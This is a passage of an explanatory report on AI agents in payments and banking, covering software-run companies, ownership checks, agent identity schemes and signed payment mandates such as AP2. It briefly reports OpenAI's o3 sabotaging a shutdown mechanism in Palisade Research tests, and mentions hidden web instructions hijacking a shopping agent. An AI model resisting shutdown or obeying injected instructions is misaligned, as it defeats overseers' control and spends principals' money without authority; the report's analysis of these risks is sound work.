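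Bayern offers two alternatives that don't depend on premise 4. In one, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company then has a member, as the statute requires, but neither has a human member. The other alternative keeps human members but makes them powerless. For example, an LLC might have 1,000 members around the world, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them in advance to vote no.

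### LoPucki's extension to corporations

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that the statutes allow an LLC with no members but thinks the pair of LLCs works. LoPucki also considers autonomous corporations possible, whereas Bayern had ruled them out on the grounds that a corporation needs a board of human directors. The board is optional in Delaware, where many US corporations are registered, because the law requires one "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's founding document. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document says that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it. Delaware granted the charter, which shows that the state's filing office will accept such a document but not how a judge would treat two companies that manage each other with nobody behind them.

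LoPucki argues that the same can be done with most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company facing a ban could move to a more permissive jurisdiction. Exceptions include India, where companies need a board of individuals, and the UK, where they need at least one human director. LoPucki also thinks these companies would be dangerous, mainly because there would be no human to imprison, while Bayern would rather deal with particular abuses as they come up.

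### What the bank would do with such a company

The scholars' dispute matters less to a bank than it might seem, because a company that no human runs can't honestly complete the bank's form. Under the ownership limb, the company must list each individual, "if any", who owns 25%, so a company without members can truthfully answer that there are none. Two LLCs that own each other can too, because tracing their ownership never leads to an individual. But the control limb has no "if any", so the company must name a human with significant responsibility for running it.

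The international definition has the same problem. According to a handbook that LoPucki quotes, a company can never be the ultimate controller, because a natural person always controls whatever a company owns. LoPucki argues that algorithmic companies would make that false. He still sees a use for the definition, because a duty to disclose beneficial owners would force such a company either to admit that software controls it or to lie, and investigators report that front men usually confess when the police confront them.

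The software could hire a human president and give the bank the president's name. If the president can overrule the software, a human controls the company. If not, the president is close to the kind of nominee that FinCEN doesn't want, but a bank that sees only a name and a job title would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

An easier way requires only one cooperating human, according to Bayern's argument as presented on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). That person can form an ordinary one-member LLC, write an operating agreement that defers to the software, and never interfere. Bayern's 2019 essay acknowledges that this arrangement is fragile, because the member can rewrite the agreement or take the money at any time. But to a bank, the paperwork is in order and shows a real owner with a real passport. Banks are much more likely to encounter this kind of company than one with no members.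 Some scholars would create a separate legal form for companies that humans own and AI systems run.

### Wyoming's experiment

Wyoming came closer than most states to writing Bayern's idea into law. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) created a special LLC for groups that run their affairs through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. Such a company could declare itself "algorithmically managed", meaning that the smart contract managed it instead of the members. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said the new laws in Wyoming and Vermont "would serve almost as safe harbors" for his techniques.

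That was generous even then, because the act required at least one member at formation and allowed algorithmic management only if someone could update the smart contracts. A year later, the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) removed the option of management by software alone, leaving it to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts. The company dissolves if all its members withdraw or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", and any interested party can ask a court to dissolve it. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* now includes the loss of human control among the grounds a company can tick.

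Neither act defines control, so it isn't clear whether one member who could update the code but never does would be enough. A founder can also avoid the special form by setting up an ordinary Wyoming LLC. That company would fall under the 90-day rule in the Wyoming Legislature's *Dissolution and Winding Up*, which again raises the question of whether an operating agreement can change the rule. Wyoming is still some evidence against Bayern's prediction that company law will keep expanding to fit new structures, because a legislature unusually friendly to software-run companies considered the question twice and decided to keep a human in them.

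### One check, many accounts

Until this year, US regulators expected a bank to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened an account. Since 2018, the bank had been able to do this by reusing its earlier information if the customer confirmed, in writing or orally, that it was still correct.

On 13 February 2026 FinCEN dropped the requirement to check a company's ownership for most new accounts. According to Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions*, a bank now has to check only when a company opens its first account there, when the bank knows facts that cast doubt on what it was told, or when its own risk procedures call for it. Banks can still check ownership at every new account.

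Suppose Lena's agent opens 40 accounts at one bank over a year, one for each project, and Lena sells her 60% after the tenth. Under the old practice, someone at the company would have had to confirm the owners before the eleventh account opened, and the bank would have had a record of any false answer. Under the order, the other 30 accounts can open without anyone confirming the owners again. The bank has to act if it learns of the sale, but a private sale of shares leaves few traces, and FinCEN doesn't require banks to recheck owners during routine reviews.

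The lost confirmations offered limited protection, since each was only the customer's word and a company that wanted to hide a new owner could have lied 30 times. But they gave the bank a regular occasion to ask. FinCEN wanted to spare banks and customers repetitive paperwork, which made sense when opening each account also took a person some time. An agent can open accounts with almost no human effort, so one check may have to cover far more of them.

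The relief applies to one company at one bank. If the agent opens accounts at 40 banks, or for 40 subsidiaries, each first account still requires a check. A bank can also write its risk procedures so that a burst of new accounts prompts it to ask again who owns the company. That would cost little and would catch at least the honest companies that forgot to mention a sale.

### Ownership registers

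A bank could rely less on the customer's word if it could compare the answers with an official register. When LoPucki was writing, a bill to create one had been before Congress for nine years and had little chance of passing, but Congress enacted it as the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021. A rule that FinCEN published in September 2022 required most small US companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN, starting in January 2024. The rule covered everyone with "substantial control" over a company, not just one person, so it might have covered Marco.

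US companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. On 21 March 2025 FinCEN narrowed the rule to foreign companies registered to do business in a US state, and this was still the rule when Davis Polk described the February 2026 order. FinCEN changed its rule but not the Act, so it could restore the duty without new legislation. For now, the bank has no federal register in which to look up Lena's company. This and the lighter account checks make the bank rely more on what the company first told it.

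The UK, by contrast, has tightened its checks. Its company registry, Companies House, has long published the names of people with significant control, which mostly means those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, but for years it accepted those names largely without checking them. New directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, and Companies House has been phasing in the requirement for existing directors and people with significant control over the following year. They can verify online with a photo ID or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. Companies House also plans to verify the people who file documents for companies, which would affect an agent that does the filing.

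This makes it much harder to register an invented director, but it doesn't show who instructs the company's agent. A UK company can also still state on the register that nobody has significant control over it.

EU countries already have central ownership registers that banks can consult, although the general public lost automatic access in many countries after a 2022 ruling by the EU's top court. Regulation 2024/1624 will apply a single definition of beneficial owner across the EU from 10 July 2027. A company will have to keep accurate details of its owners and send them to the register, and a bank that finds a mismatch between the register and its own records will generally have to report it. The definition covers someone like Marco if he really controls the company. But if the company doesn't report him, he will be missing from both the register and the bank's records, so the bank will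 find no mismatch.

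## What it means to identify an agent

Even if a bank's records name the right company and the right owners, an agent's request reaches the bank as data from a server somewhere, and someone has to connect that data to those names. The usual proposal is to give the agent an identity of its own. That means deciding what "the agent" is, and there are at least five candidates:

- the AI model, which millions of other people may also be using
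- one running copy of the model, which may exist for a few seconds
- the software key that the copy uses to sign its messages
- the deployment, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and owner
- the service that a company sells under a brand name

A model, a running copy, a key and a brand name are each a poor way to identify an agent. A shop that blocked a whole model because one person's copy misbehaved would turn away everyone else who uses it. A running copy may be gone before anybody complains. A key is data, so software can copy it. A shop can use a brand name to find the company to call, but not to find out which of that company's customers was buying.

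In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) identify an agent by its deployment. They would record the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the access rights, where everything runs, who is accountable for it, and the date. They chose the deployment because the same product can do little harm with read-only access in a test environment but a lot with live credentials.

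Many agents have nothing like this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online login standards, states that an agent's identity is often just a client ID, the label a program receives when it registers with another service. The Model Context Protocol, through which Meow's customers connect their agents, has relied on a registration method that lets any program obtain such a label without naming a developer or anyone else accountable for it. The label may help a service recognize a program it has seen before, but not determine whose it is.

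### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that "identity" covers two separate needs. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting actors, each with coherent goals. If Lena's agent orders the wrong printer, thin identity links the order to Lena. Thick identity would also show whether the same actor overpaid a supplier last month.

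In the paper's main example, a user allows a home assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and gives small jobs to cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's door because one of these agents got onto a defense contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the copy that approved the connection.

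With thin identity, we could find the person behind that copy, if there was one. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity as well, because a user often can't predict or watch what an agent does, so punishing the user won't prevent all the harm. When a Walmart employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee, even if it also punishes Walmart. Software that pursues goals also changes course when an option becomes worse for those goals, so a penalty might deter it whether or not it is conscious. But the penalty has to affect whatever has the goals. If everyone blames Anna for what her identical twin Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty.

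The argument is weakest where it moves from employees to software. The legal scholar Jack Balkin thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. That seems right for payments at present, because an agent spends its principal's money. If Lena's agent were fined, the money would come from her company.

Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", which AIs would run and humans would own. Each company would have its own assets, disclose its owners, and need its digital certificate for every official act. They expect the AIs in charge to share the certificate only with AIs that have the same goals, since any other AI could spend the company's money on its own projects. Companies that shared it with the wrong AIs would go broke. The law could then count companies instead of agents. No such companies exist yet, and this is a prediction about how they would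 evolve.

### Copies, new models and shared keys

Suppose Lena's agent starts a dozen copies of itself to compare printer prices, and one of them places an order. Thin identity is still easy to establish, as long as every copy's requests can be traced to the company. The number of actors in the thick sense is much less clear. The copies might count as one actor at first because they start with the same goal, but as twelve after a week of separate instructions and memories. Watching them may not settle the question, because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

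There is a little evidence on how models treat their own copies. Arbel and colleagues report that in July 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a sentence saying that the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. The evidence is weak because the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more serious.

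If the developer replaces the model, Lena's company is still the principal, so thin identity is unaffected. In the thick sense, however, the agent may be a different actor under the same name. Hsu and colleagues avoid this question by treating a new model version as a change that can invalidate whatever anyone had established about the deployment.

Sharing a key causes more trouble because it can defeat thin identity too. If all twelve copies sign with a key that belongs to Lena's company, nobody can tell which copy placed the order, but the order can still be traced to the company. If a provider signs for all its customers with one key, the signature identifies only the provider. To trace the order to Lena, a shop would need the provider's records or another document attached to the request.

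### Which kind financial rules need

Financial rules depend on thin identity because KYC and sanctions checks apply to people and companies. A suspicious activity report that named a model version but no person would be of little use to investigators.

Three links connect an action by a company's agent to the people behind it: from the action to the agent, from the agent to the company, and from the company to its human owners. A credential that ties an agent to a verified company covers only the second link, so it doesn't replace checks on who owns the company.

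A bank also has practical reasons to tell agents apart. If a florist's purchasing agent starts paying the wrong people, the bank would like to cut off that agent and leave the florist's account open. It might also want to learn what behavior is normal for that agent. For this it needs a label that stays the same from day to day but doesn't have to track the agent's goals, so the bank doesn't need thick identity in the full sense.

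### Keys, signatures and signed web requests

Nearly all the proposed systems rest on key pairs. A program generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. To sign a message, it puts the message and the private key through a formula that produces a short string, the signature. Anyone can then put the message, the signature and the public key through a second formula that gives yes or no:

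Sign(private key, message) = signature

Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

A digital signature passes verification only if someone signed that exact message with the matching private key. Changing $240 to $2,400 in the message makes the check fail. In practice, nobody can work out the private key from the public one. But if a thief copies the private key, or fifty copies of an agent share it, all of their signatures are equally valid.

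Web Bot Auth applies this to web requests. Websites have long recognized automated visitors by the name a program sends, which anyone can fake, or by its network address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents servers to thousands of customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider sign every request instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

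1. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. It must include at least the site's name or the full address of the page. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time (preferably within 24 hours) and a fingerprint of the public key.
2. It signs these with the private key and attaches the signature, usually along with a web address where the site can find the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
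4. The site can also require a random number that it accepts only once, so that nobody can capture the request and send it again.

A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever controls the key, which is useful if the shop already trusts them. But a fraudster can publish a key at a web address as easily as anyone else. The minimum signature also covers the site's name but not the contents of the order, so a shop can't rely on it to show that the agent asked for one printer and not ten.

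Meunier and Major also write that the signing key "MUST NOT be tied to a specific human individual", because websites could otherwise use it to track people. The key should represent a company, a role or an automated service. Several parties can sign one request, but their signatures don't by themselves show that anyone delegated or consented to anything. Web Bot Auth is still an individual draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and Meunier and Major have filed it as informational, not as a proposed standard.

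Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, using the same kind of signature but adding a registry of approved agents. Merchants or the firms that run their websites check each signature against this registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants to rebuild the signed text from the request and use the agent's public key to check the signature against it. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that each signature is valid for one merchant's domain and one kind of action, either browsing or paying.

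The agent can also send payment data and details that help the merchant recognize the shopper. According to Legal Context Protocol, an outside project that has looked at building on Visa's design, the agent signs these with the same private key as the request, and the shopper doesn't sign them. So the merchant has only an approved agent's claim about who the shopper is, which may be enough for an ordinary purchase such as a pair of shoes.

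### Credentials and identity tokens

Someone has to vouch for the link between a key and a person. With a verifiable credential, an issuer does this by adding a second signature. The issuer checks Lena's company and signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to an agent of that company. At the shop, the agent presents the statement and signs a fresh message with the matching private key. The shop can check both signatures without contacting the issuer. A thief who copies only the statement can't use it, because signing the fresh message requires the private key.

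KYAPay, from the US company Skyfire, is easier to adopt but doesn't yet have that protection. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) defines a small signed file, or token, that an agent sends with its request. A "know your agent" (KYA) token has separate entries for the principal, the platform that hosts the agent and the agent itself. The issuer is supposed to run ordinary identity checks on people and companies before it signs. A companion token carries payment details.

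The principal's entry is labeled "human identity", but a principal can be a person or an organization. For Lena's errand, the entry could describe her company without mentioning her. The November 2026 draft also limits tracking by requiring the token's main identifier for an agent and its principal to be different at each shop. Two shops therefore can't use it to match their records unless the issuer helps them.

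*Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) describes the KYAPay token as a bearer token, meaning that whoever holds it can use it. A thief who copies the token can present it until it expires. The designers limit the damage by making tokens short-lived and valid at only one shop. They also plan to have issuers write the agent's public key into the token and have agents sign each request with the matching private key. A stolen token would then be useless without the private key.

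That plan is hard to combine with Web Bot Auth. If each of a provider's customers had their own agent key, the key would arguably identify a specific human, which Web Bot Auth forbids. If all the customers shared one key, the signature wouldn't show that the provider had attached the right customer's token.

KYAPay could also help banks tell agents from customers who log in themselves. *KYAPay Token Exchange* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how an agent trades its token for an ordinary access pass at the service it wants to use. This exchange shows the service that an agent is using the account and on whose behalf.

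### One order, from agent to shop

Suppose Lena's company uses an assistant that another firm hosts, and she tells it to buy a $240 printer. An issuer has already verified the company and recorded that this assistant acts for the company. The assistant gets a KYA token for the shop, adds it to the order, then signs and sends the request. The shop's traffic filter checks the signature on the request, then checks the token's issuer signature, shop name and expiry time. If the order comes through Visa's protocol, the shop also looks for the assistant's key in Visa's registry.

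| What the shop checks | What a valid result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Someone with the hosting firm's private key signed a request to this shop, within the time limit | Whether any customer is behind the request |
| Visa signature | The holder of an approved agent's key signed a request to browse or to pay at this shop | Whether the shopper took part |
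| KYA token | An issuer vouches for a principal, a platform and an agent, for use at this shop | Whether the sender is that agent, and whether the principal wanted a printer |
| KYA token with the agent's key in it (planned) | An issuer vouches for all three, and the sender holds the key that the issuer recorded | Whether the principal wanted a printer |

The hosting firm, the agent and the issuer hold the keys that made these signatures. Lena signed nothing, and the issuer may have checked her company months ago. If hidden instructions on a web page tricked the assistant into ordering forty printers, every signature in the table could still be valid. Agarwal and colleagues describe KYAPay as an answer to the question "did a verified human authorize this agent?", and at best it answers only that. To learn whether Lena authorized this order, the shop would need a signed record of her instructions.

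### China's two-agency scheme

A KYAPay issuer knows both who the principal is and which agent acts for them. A Chinese national system splits that knowledge between two government bodies. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for organizations that built or run parts of the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*.

A person starts in an application from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The application sends them to an identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their identity and face. The ministry confirms to the center that the person is real and gives it a reference number, but not the person's name. Each organization that uses the ministry's service receives a different number for the same person. The person then registers each agent's public key with the center, which issues a verifiable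 credential for it.

When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a proof based on that credential. The proof shows that a verified person is behind the agent without revealing who, and the service keeps it as evidence. For a company's agent, a national registry of organizations, rather than the ministry, checks the identity.

| Who | What they hold | Can they name the person? |
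|---|---|---|
| A shop or other service | The agent's identifier and its proofs | No |
| Several shops together | A joint record of what the agent did | Not from the identity system, though the agent's behavior may give the person away |
| The State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | No, but it can see that several agents belong to one person |
| The Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's identity | Yes, but it can't tell which agents are theirs |
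| A court or law-enforcement body | Whatever it compels the other two to hand over | Yes, by compelling both |
| A victim of the agent | The agent's identifier, at most | No, only by triggering a legal trace |

To trace an agent, the authority first requires the center to hand over the reference number, then requires the ministry to match that number to a name. Only law and policy prevent improper requests. He et al. state that no technical control would block one, that the system doesn't notify the person, and that nobody can combine the two agencies' logs to audit a whole trace. The ministry also runs the police, and law-enforcement bodies may request traces, so in some cases the same ministry might both request a trace and supply the name. He et al. concede that a cryptographic design, in which several parties must cooperate to recover a name, would resist abuse better.

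The ministry's identity service already exists, under rules that took effect in July 2025. The agent layer was built and in internal testing when the paper appeared, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so the paper has no figures on use or misuse. Three safeguards are only proposals: an oversight body that could compare both sets of logs, regular reviews of the tracing powers, and published statistics. Linking an agent is voluntary under current law, though services can refuse agents without a credential.

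He and his colleagues also accept that the system can't always tell one agent from another. If an agent starts sub-agents that use the same connection software, they share its key, so a trace leads to the person behind the group but not to the sub-agent that acted. The trace provides only thin identity, not thick identity, but that should be enough to find someone to sue.

A scheme that proves only that some verified person stands behind an agent would suit a shop better than a bank. A bank has to know its customer's name, so this proof wouldn't be enough to open an account.

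### What "know your agent" programs check

Much of the checking in programs sold as "know your agent" is still of people and companies. When a customer enrolls, the issuer runs ordinary identity checks on them and links them to an agent. When the agent visits a site, a filter checks its signature or token, and the site decides whether to let it in. The credit bureau Experian has announced a framework like this. According to Skyfire, Cloudflare does the checking at the edge of its network and Skyfire supplies the identity and payment technology. Skyfire sells part of this system, so its announcement is better evidence of what the partners intend than of how many bad agents they stop.

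Inside companies, the leading identity vendors register each agent, tie it to a verified human or organization and log what it does, according to He and colleagues. Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners published a broader model in July 2026. In Hsu and colleagues' summary of that model, a financial firm checks an agent's identity, its authority and the firm's own risk limits before each action.

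These programs may have the least information about the agent itself. Agarwal and Jones write that the level of assurance for an agent's identity details "varies dramatically". Some agents are long-running services with well-protected keys, while others exist for a single request. An issuer can inspect a passport or a company registration, but it may have to take the operator's word for which software is running.

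Common standards would help here, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on them. Its cybersecurity center has opened a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and agent identity is also on the agenda of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. In their September 2026 survey of the field, Hsu and colleagues list the cybersecurity center's project but no finished NIST standard. They also find that companies increasingly issue agent identifiers in their own formats.

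### A known agent can still be a bad one

Lena's agent could pass every check and still send $48,000 instead of $4,800. Hsu, who was acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and his colleagues make the general point that a credential can establish who is acting and with what authority, but is no evidence that the agent will stay within its limits.

He et al. argue that identity serves a different purpose from monitoring, reputation and preventive controls, which all help but don't give an injured party someone to hold responsible. Even a complete record of an anonymous agent's actions leaves the victim with nobody to sue. This is a good argument for identifying agents when a court can put the harm right, but it is weaker when a company needs to recover its $48,000 by Friday.

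Hsu and colleagues reply, more constructively, that evidence of reliability has to be attached to something, and they propose a profile for each deployment. The profile would record how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The agent's credential would point to the profile, so a payment service could look up what the agent is fit to do. In their example, a bank's agent sorts out failed payments but may not move funds. When the vendor ships a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has tested the agent again.

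Such a profile would make an identifier much more useful, but the proposal is a working draft and would take a lot of effort to carry out. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. For platforms where employees build agents on that scale, Hsu and colleagues would add a profile of the platform itself that limits what any agent built there can do. The two lower grades of profile would rest on the institution's own evidence and tests. Only the top grade would require an independent assessor, and nobody has yet settled who would qualify.

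Reputation is harder to build, because it requires an identifier that lasts. Under the Chinese scheme, a shop that bans one agent can't stop the same person from registering another, since it never learns who the person is. The State Information Center can cut off all of a person's agents without revealing a name, but only when an authorized government agency formally asks it to. KYAPay's designers want shops to be able to block one malicious user without blocking everyone on the same platform, which would depend on the issuer recognizing the user when they come back with a new agent.

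## How an agent proves what it is allowed to do

Authentication establishes who is acting, but not the actor's authority, which is what it may do, for whom and until when. For example, Lena allowed her agent one payment of $4,800, but a bank can identify the agent without knowing about that limit.

When a person pays online, one click mostly settles who is paying and what they agreed to, because the customer has logged in and the button states the amount. An agent may get its instructions from a scanned invoice and a spoken request, or from a long email thread with "please deal with this" at the top. South points out that the agent then has to infer the limits of its authority from material that contains no clear statement of consent.

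### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law, the law on people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. One is actual authority, which is permission given by the principal, the person being acted for. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, an assistant has actual authority to do something if he or she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. If Lena tells a human assistant to pay an invoice, the assistant can probably also pay a small late fee printed on it, but probably has no authority to pay the invoice if he or she knows Lena paid it yesterday, even though her words cover it.

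Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal. Suppose Lena's company introduces the assistant to a supplier as its head of purchasing, then privately tells the assistant to stay under $5,000. If the assistant orders $9,000 of paper, the supplier can usually hold the company to the order. But the assistant can't create this authority just by claiming to work for Lena. English law is similar on both points.

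### Software as the company's instrument

These tests are hard to apply to software because a legal agency relationship requires two persons who both agree to it, and software isn't a person. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way its user didn't anticipate.

So the "authority" of Lena's agent is shorthand for her company's own earlier decision to pay under certain conditions, which the software later carries out. Courts have reasoned this way about simpler machines. In a 1971 English case about a car park's automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning treated the offer to the motorist as coming from the owner, who had set the machine up to take money.

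Unlike a ticket machine, which does the same thing every time, Lena's agent makes choices. Her $4,800 limit doesn't protect the company if everything the agent does counts as the company's act. If only acts within the limit count, the supplier and the bank need some way to know the limit. A court can't easily ask what the software reasonably believed Lena wanted, so it would have to rely heavily on any record of her instructions. Gong describes the question for financial firms as whether every economically material step stayed inside the principal's mandate, which nobody can answer without a record of the mandate.

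If a bookkeeping service runs the software, the service itself can be a legal agent, and the ordinary law of authority applies to it.

### From shared passwords to signed mandates

The crudest way to give an agent access is to hand over a password, as some bank customers already do. The agent can then do anything the customer can. South calls this impersonation and wants services to replace it with delegation, in which an agent proves it has limited permission to act and remains distinguishable from the user.

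OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, gets part of the way there.

1. The bookkeeping app sends Lena to her bank's own login page.
2. She logs in there, so the app never learns her password.
3. The bank shows her what the app is asking for, such as permission to read transactions, and she agrees.
4. The bank gives the app an access token, which is a temporary pass limited to those permissions.
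5. The app presents the token with each request until the token expires or the bank cancels it.

The permissions are often broad categories like "payments". A 2023 extension to OAuth lets an app ask for a much narrower permission, such as one transfer of a stated amount to a stated payee. But the token still works only between Lena, the app and one bank. A supplier that has never dealt with the bank can't use it to learn what she approved.

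South thinks the existing standard works well when the user is present and everything happens inside one organization, but less well when an agent works for days across several companies. The agent can ask Lena every time, but she will soon approve requests without reading them. Or it can ask once for permissions broad enough to cover whatever comes up.

A mandate is meant to avoid that choice. It is a signed record of what the principal has authorised and within what limits. Several companies can check it even if they have never dealt with one another.

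### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. On 28 April 2026 it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The FIDO Alliance says people from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group.

*Agents of Commerce* describes three mandates in the first version of AP2: an intent mandate that held the buyer's rules, such as a top price, a cart mandate that covered the seller's side of the sale, and a third that recorded the user's authorisation of the payment. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Each can be open, which sets limits without specifying an order, or closed,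 which covers one exact order. An open checkout mandate does roughly what the intent mandate did, and a closed one replaces the cart mandate.

If Lena is present, she simply approves the finished order. If she wants the agent to buy without her, it works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from what she asked for.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen with no AI model behind it, shows her the terms. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface creates the signed mandates. Both include the agent's public key.
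3. The agent puts an order together, and the supplier signs the final version of it.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own private key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates, open and closed, to the credential provider, which is typically a digital wallet. The wallet checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks the order against her limits, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. Both issue signed receipts.

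Ordinary code has to do all of this checking, even at a company that uses an AI model to talk to customers. AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from hijacking an AI model, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and try to limit what it can spend.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the fields of a closed payment mandate. For Lena's invoice they would look like this:

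| Field | What it contains | Lena's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of mandate and its version | Closed payment mandate, version 1 |
| Transaction ID | A fingerprint of the order that the supplier signed | A string of letters and digits |
| Payee | The merchant's identifier and name, and optionally its website | The supplier |
| Amount | A currency and a whole number of cents | USD, 480000 |
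| Payment instrument | The card or other means of payment | The company's card |
| Payment initiation provider (optional) | A firm that starts the payment for the user | None |
| Execution date (optional) | When to pay | Blank, which means now |
| Risk data (optional) | Warning signs that the trusted surface collected | Perhaps her device |
| Creation and expiry times (optional) | When the mandate starts and stops being valid | Today, and an hour later |

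An open payment mandate can limit the payees, the payment instruments, the firms that can initiate payments, the dates and the size of each payment. It can allow repeat payments up to a maximum number and total budget, and it can tie the payment to a particular open checkout mandate. That checkout mandate can restrict the merchants and list the acceptable items and quantities.

AP2 is still unclear about the units for spending limits. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition is 100.50. The budget field doesn't state its unit, and its example, 1000.00, looks like dollars. If Lena's wallet writes her $5,000 budget in cents, as 500000, and another company's software reads that as dollars, her limit becomes $500,000.

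No field contains the name of Lena's company or evidence that she may spend its money. AP2's "user" is the human who starts the task and provides the financial authority. A mandate might therefore prove that someone unlocked the company's card credential and approved a purchase, but whether the company had authorized that person is still a question of ordinary agency law.

### Who signs, and what the bank sees

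An open mandate may carry either Lena's signature or that of the company that provides her agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes both arrangements. In the first, Lena approves the mandate with a credential from an issuer that the wallet and the supplier trust. In the second, the company obtains her approval on its own screen and signs with its own key. The sample open mandates in the documentation use a key labelled as the agent provider's.

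The second arrangement provides weaker legal evidence against Lena's company. Apparent authority has to come from something the principal said or did, and here the wallet has only the provider's statement that she agreed. That may well be enough if her company signed up with the provider on those terms, but a court would have to look at the contract and the provider's logs as well as the mandate.

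AP2 also limits what each party sees. The supplier gets the checkout mandate, which includes the items. The wallet, the card network and the payment processor get the payment mandate, which includes the payee, the amount and a fingerprint of the order, but not the order itself. The agent is supposed to reveal only the limits relevant to the purchase, so if Lena approved three suppliers, the wallet doesn't need to learn about the other two.

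Lena's bank, which issued the card, may get even less information. Under AP2, the agent may share the payment mandate with the bank, and the transaction may include a signal that an agent took part. The bank could then check that a $4,800 payment was within a $5,000 limit. It couldn't tell whether the order was for printer paper or gift cards, and it wouldn't have the conversation in which Lena explained what she wanted. In a dispute, someone can match the two mandates through the fingerprint, but AP2 leaves others to decide how the bank would obtain the checkout mandate and how long anyone must keep it.

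PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't yet routinely share details of what the consumer authorised. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. Its proposed "Intent Services" would let the parties register a consumer's authorisation and retrieve it before, during or after a payment. A bank could then look up Lena's limit even if nobody had attached it to the transaction.

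### Tokens from Mastercard, Stripe and OpenAI

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token that stands in for the card number. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and has also given to the FIDO Alliance, is a format for proving what the user approved. It links the user to a cryptographic key, often one on the user's own device, and records the limits on what the agent may do. The merchant and the card issuer can each see different parts of the record.

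Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines and communicates consent, while Verifiable Intent proves it. But their roles overlap, because AP2's mandates also contain signatures and limits and show different information to different parties. Verifiable Intent doesn't depend on AP2, though, so a bank could use it to check payments from agents that use another protocol.

Stripe, the payment company, and OpenAI published a simpler design, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. The shopping platform passes the buyer's card details to a payment company and gets back a token with an allowance attached. In the first version, the allowance limited the token to one use, with one merchant, in one checkout session, and set a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Stripe's own Shared Payment Token works similarly. The seller can charge it only within its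 limits, and the platform can cancel it.

These tokens are easier to adopt than mandates because the payment company enforces the limits and the seller has little to check. But they are weaker evidence of what the buyer wanted. A token with a $5,000 limit shows that the platform asked for that limit, but the bank would need the platform's records to find out whether Lena chose it.

### Testing a $5,000 mandate

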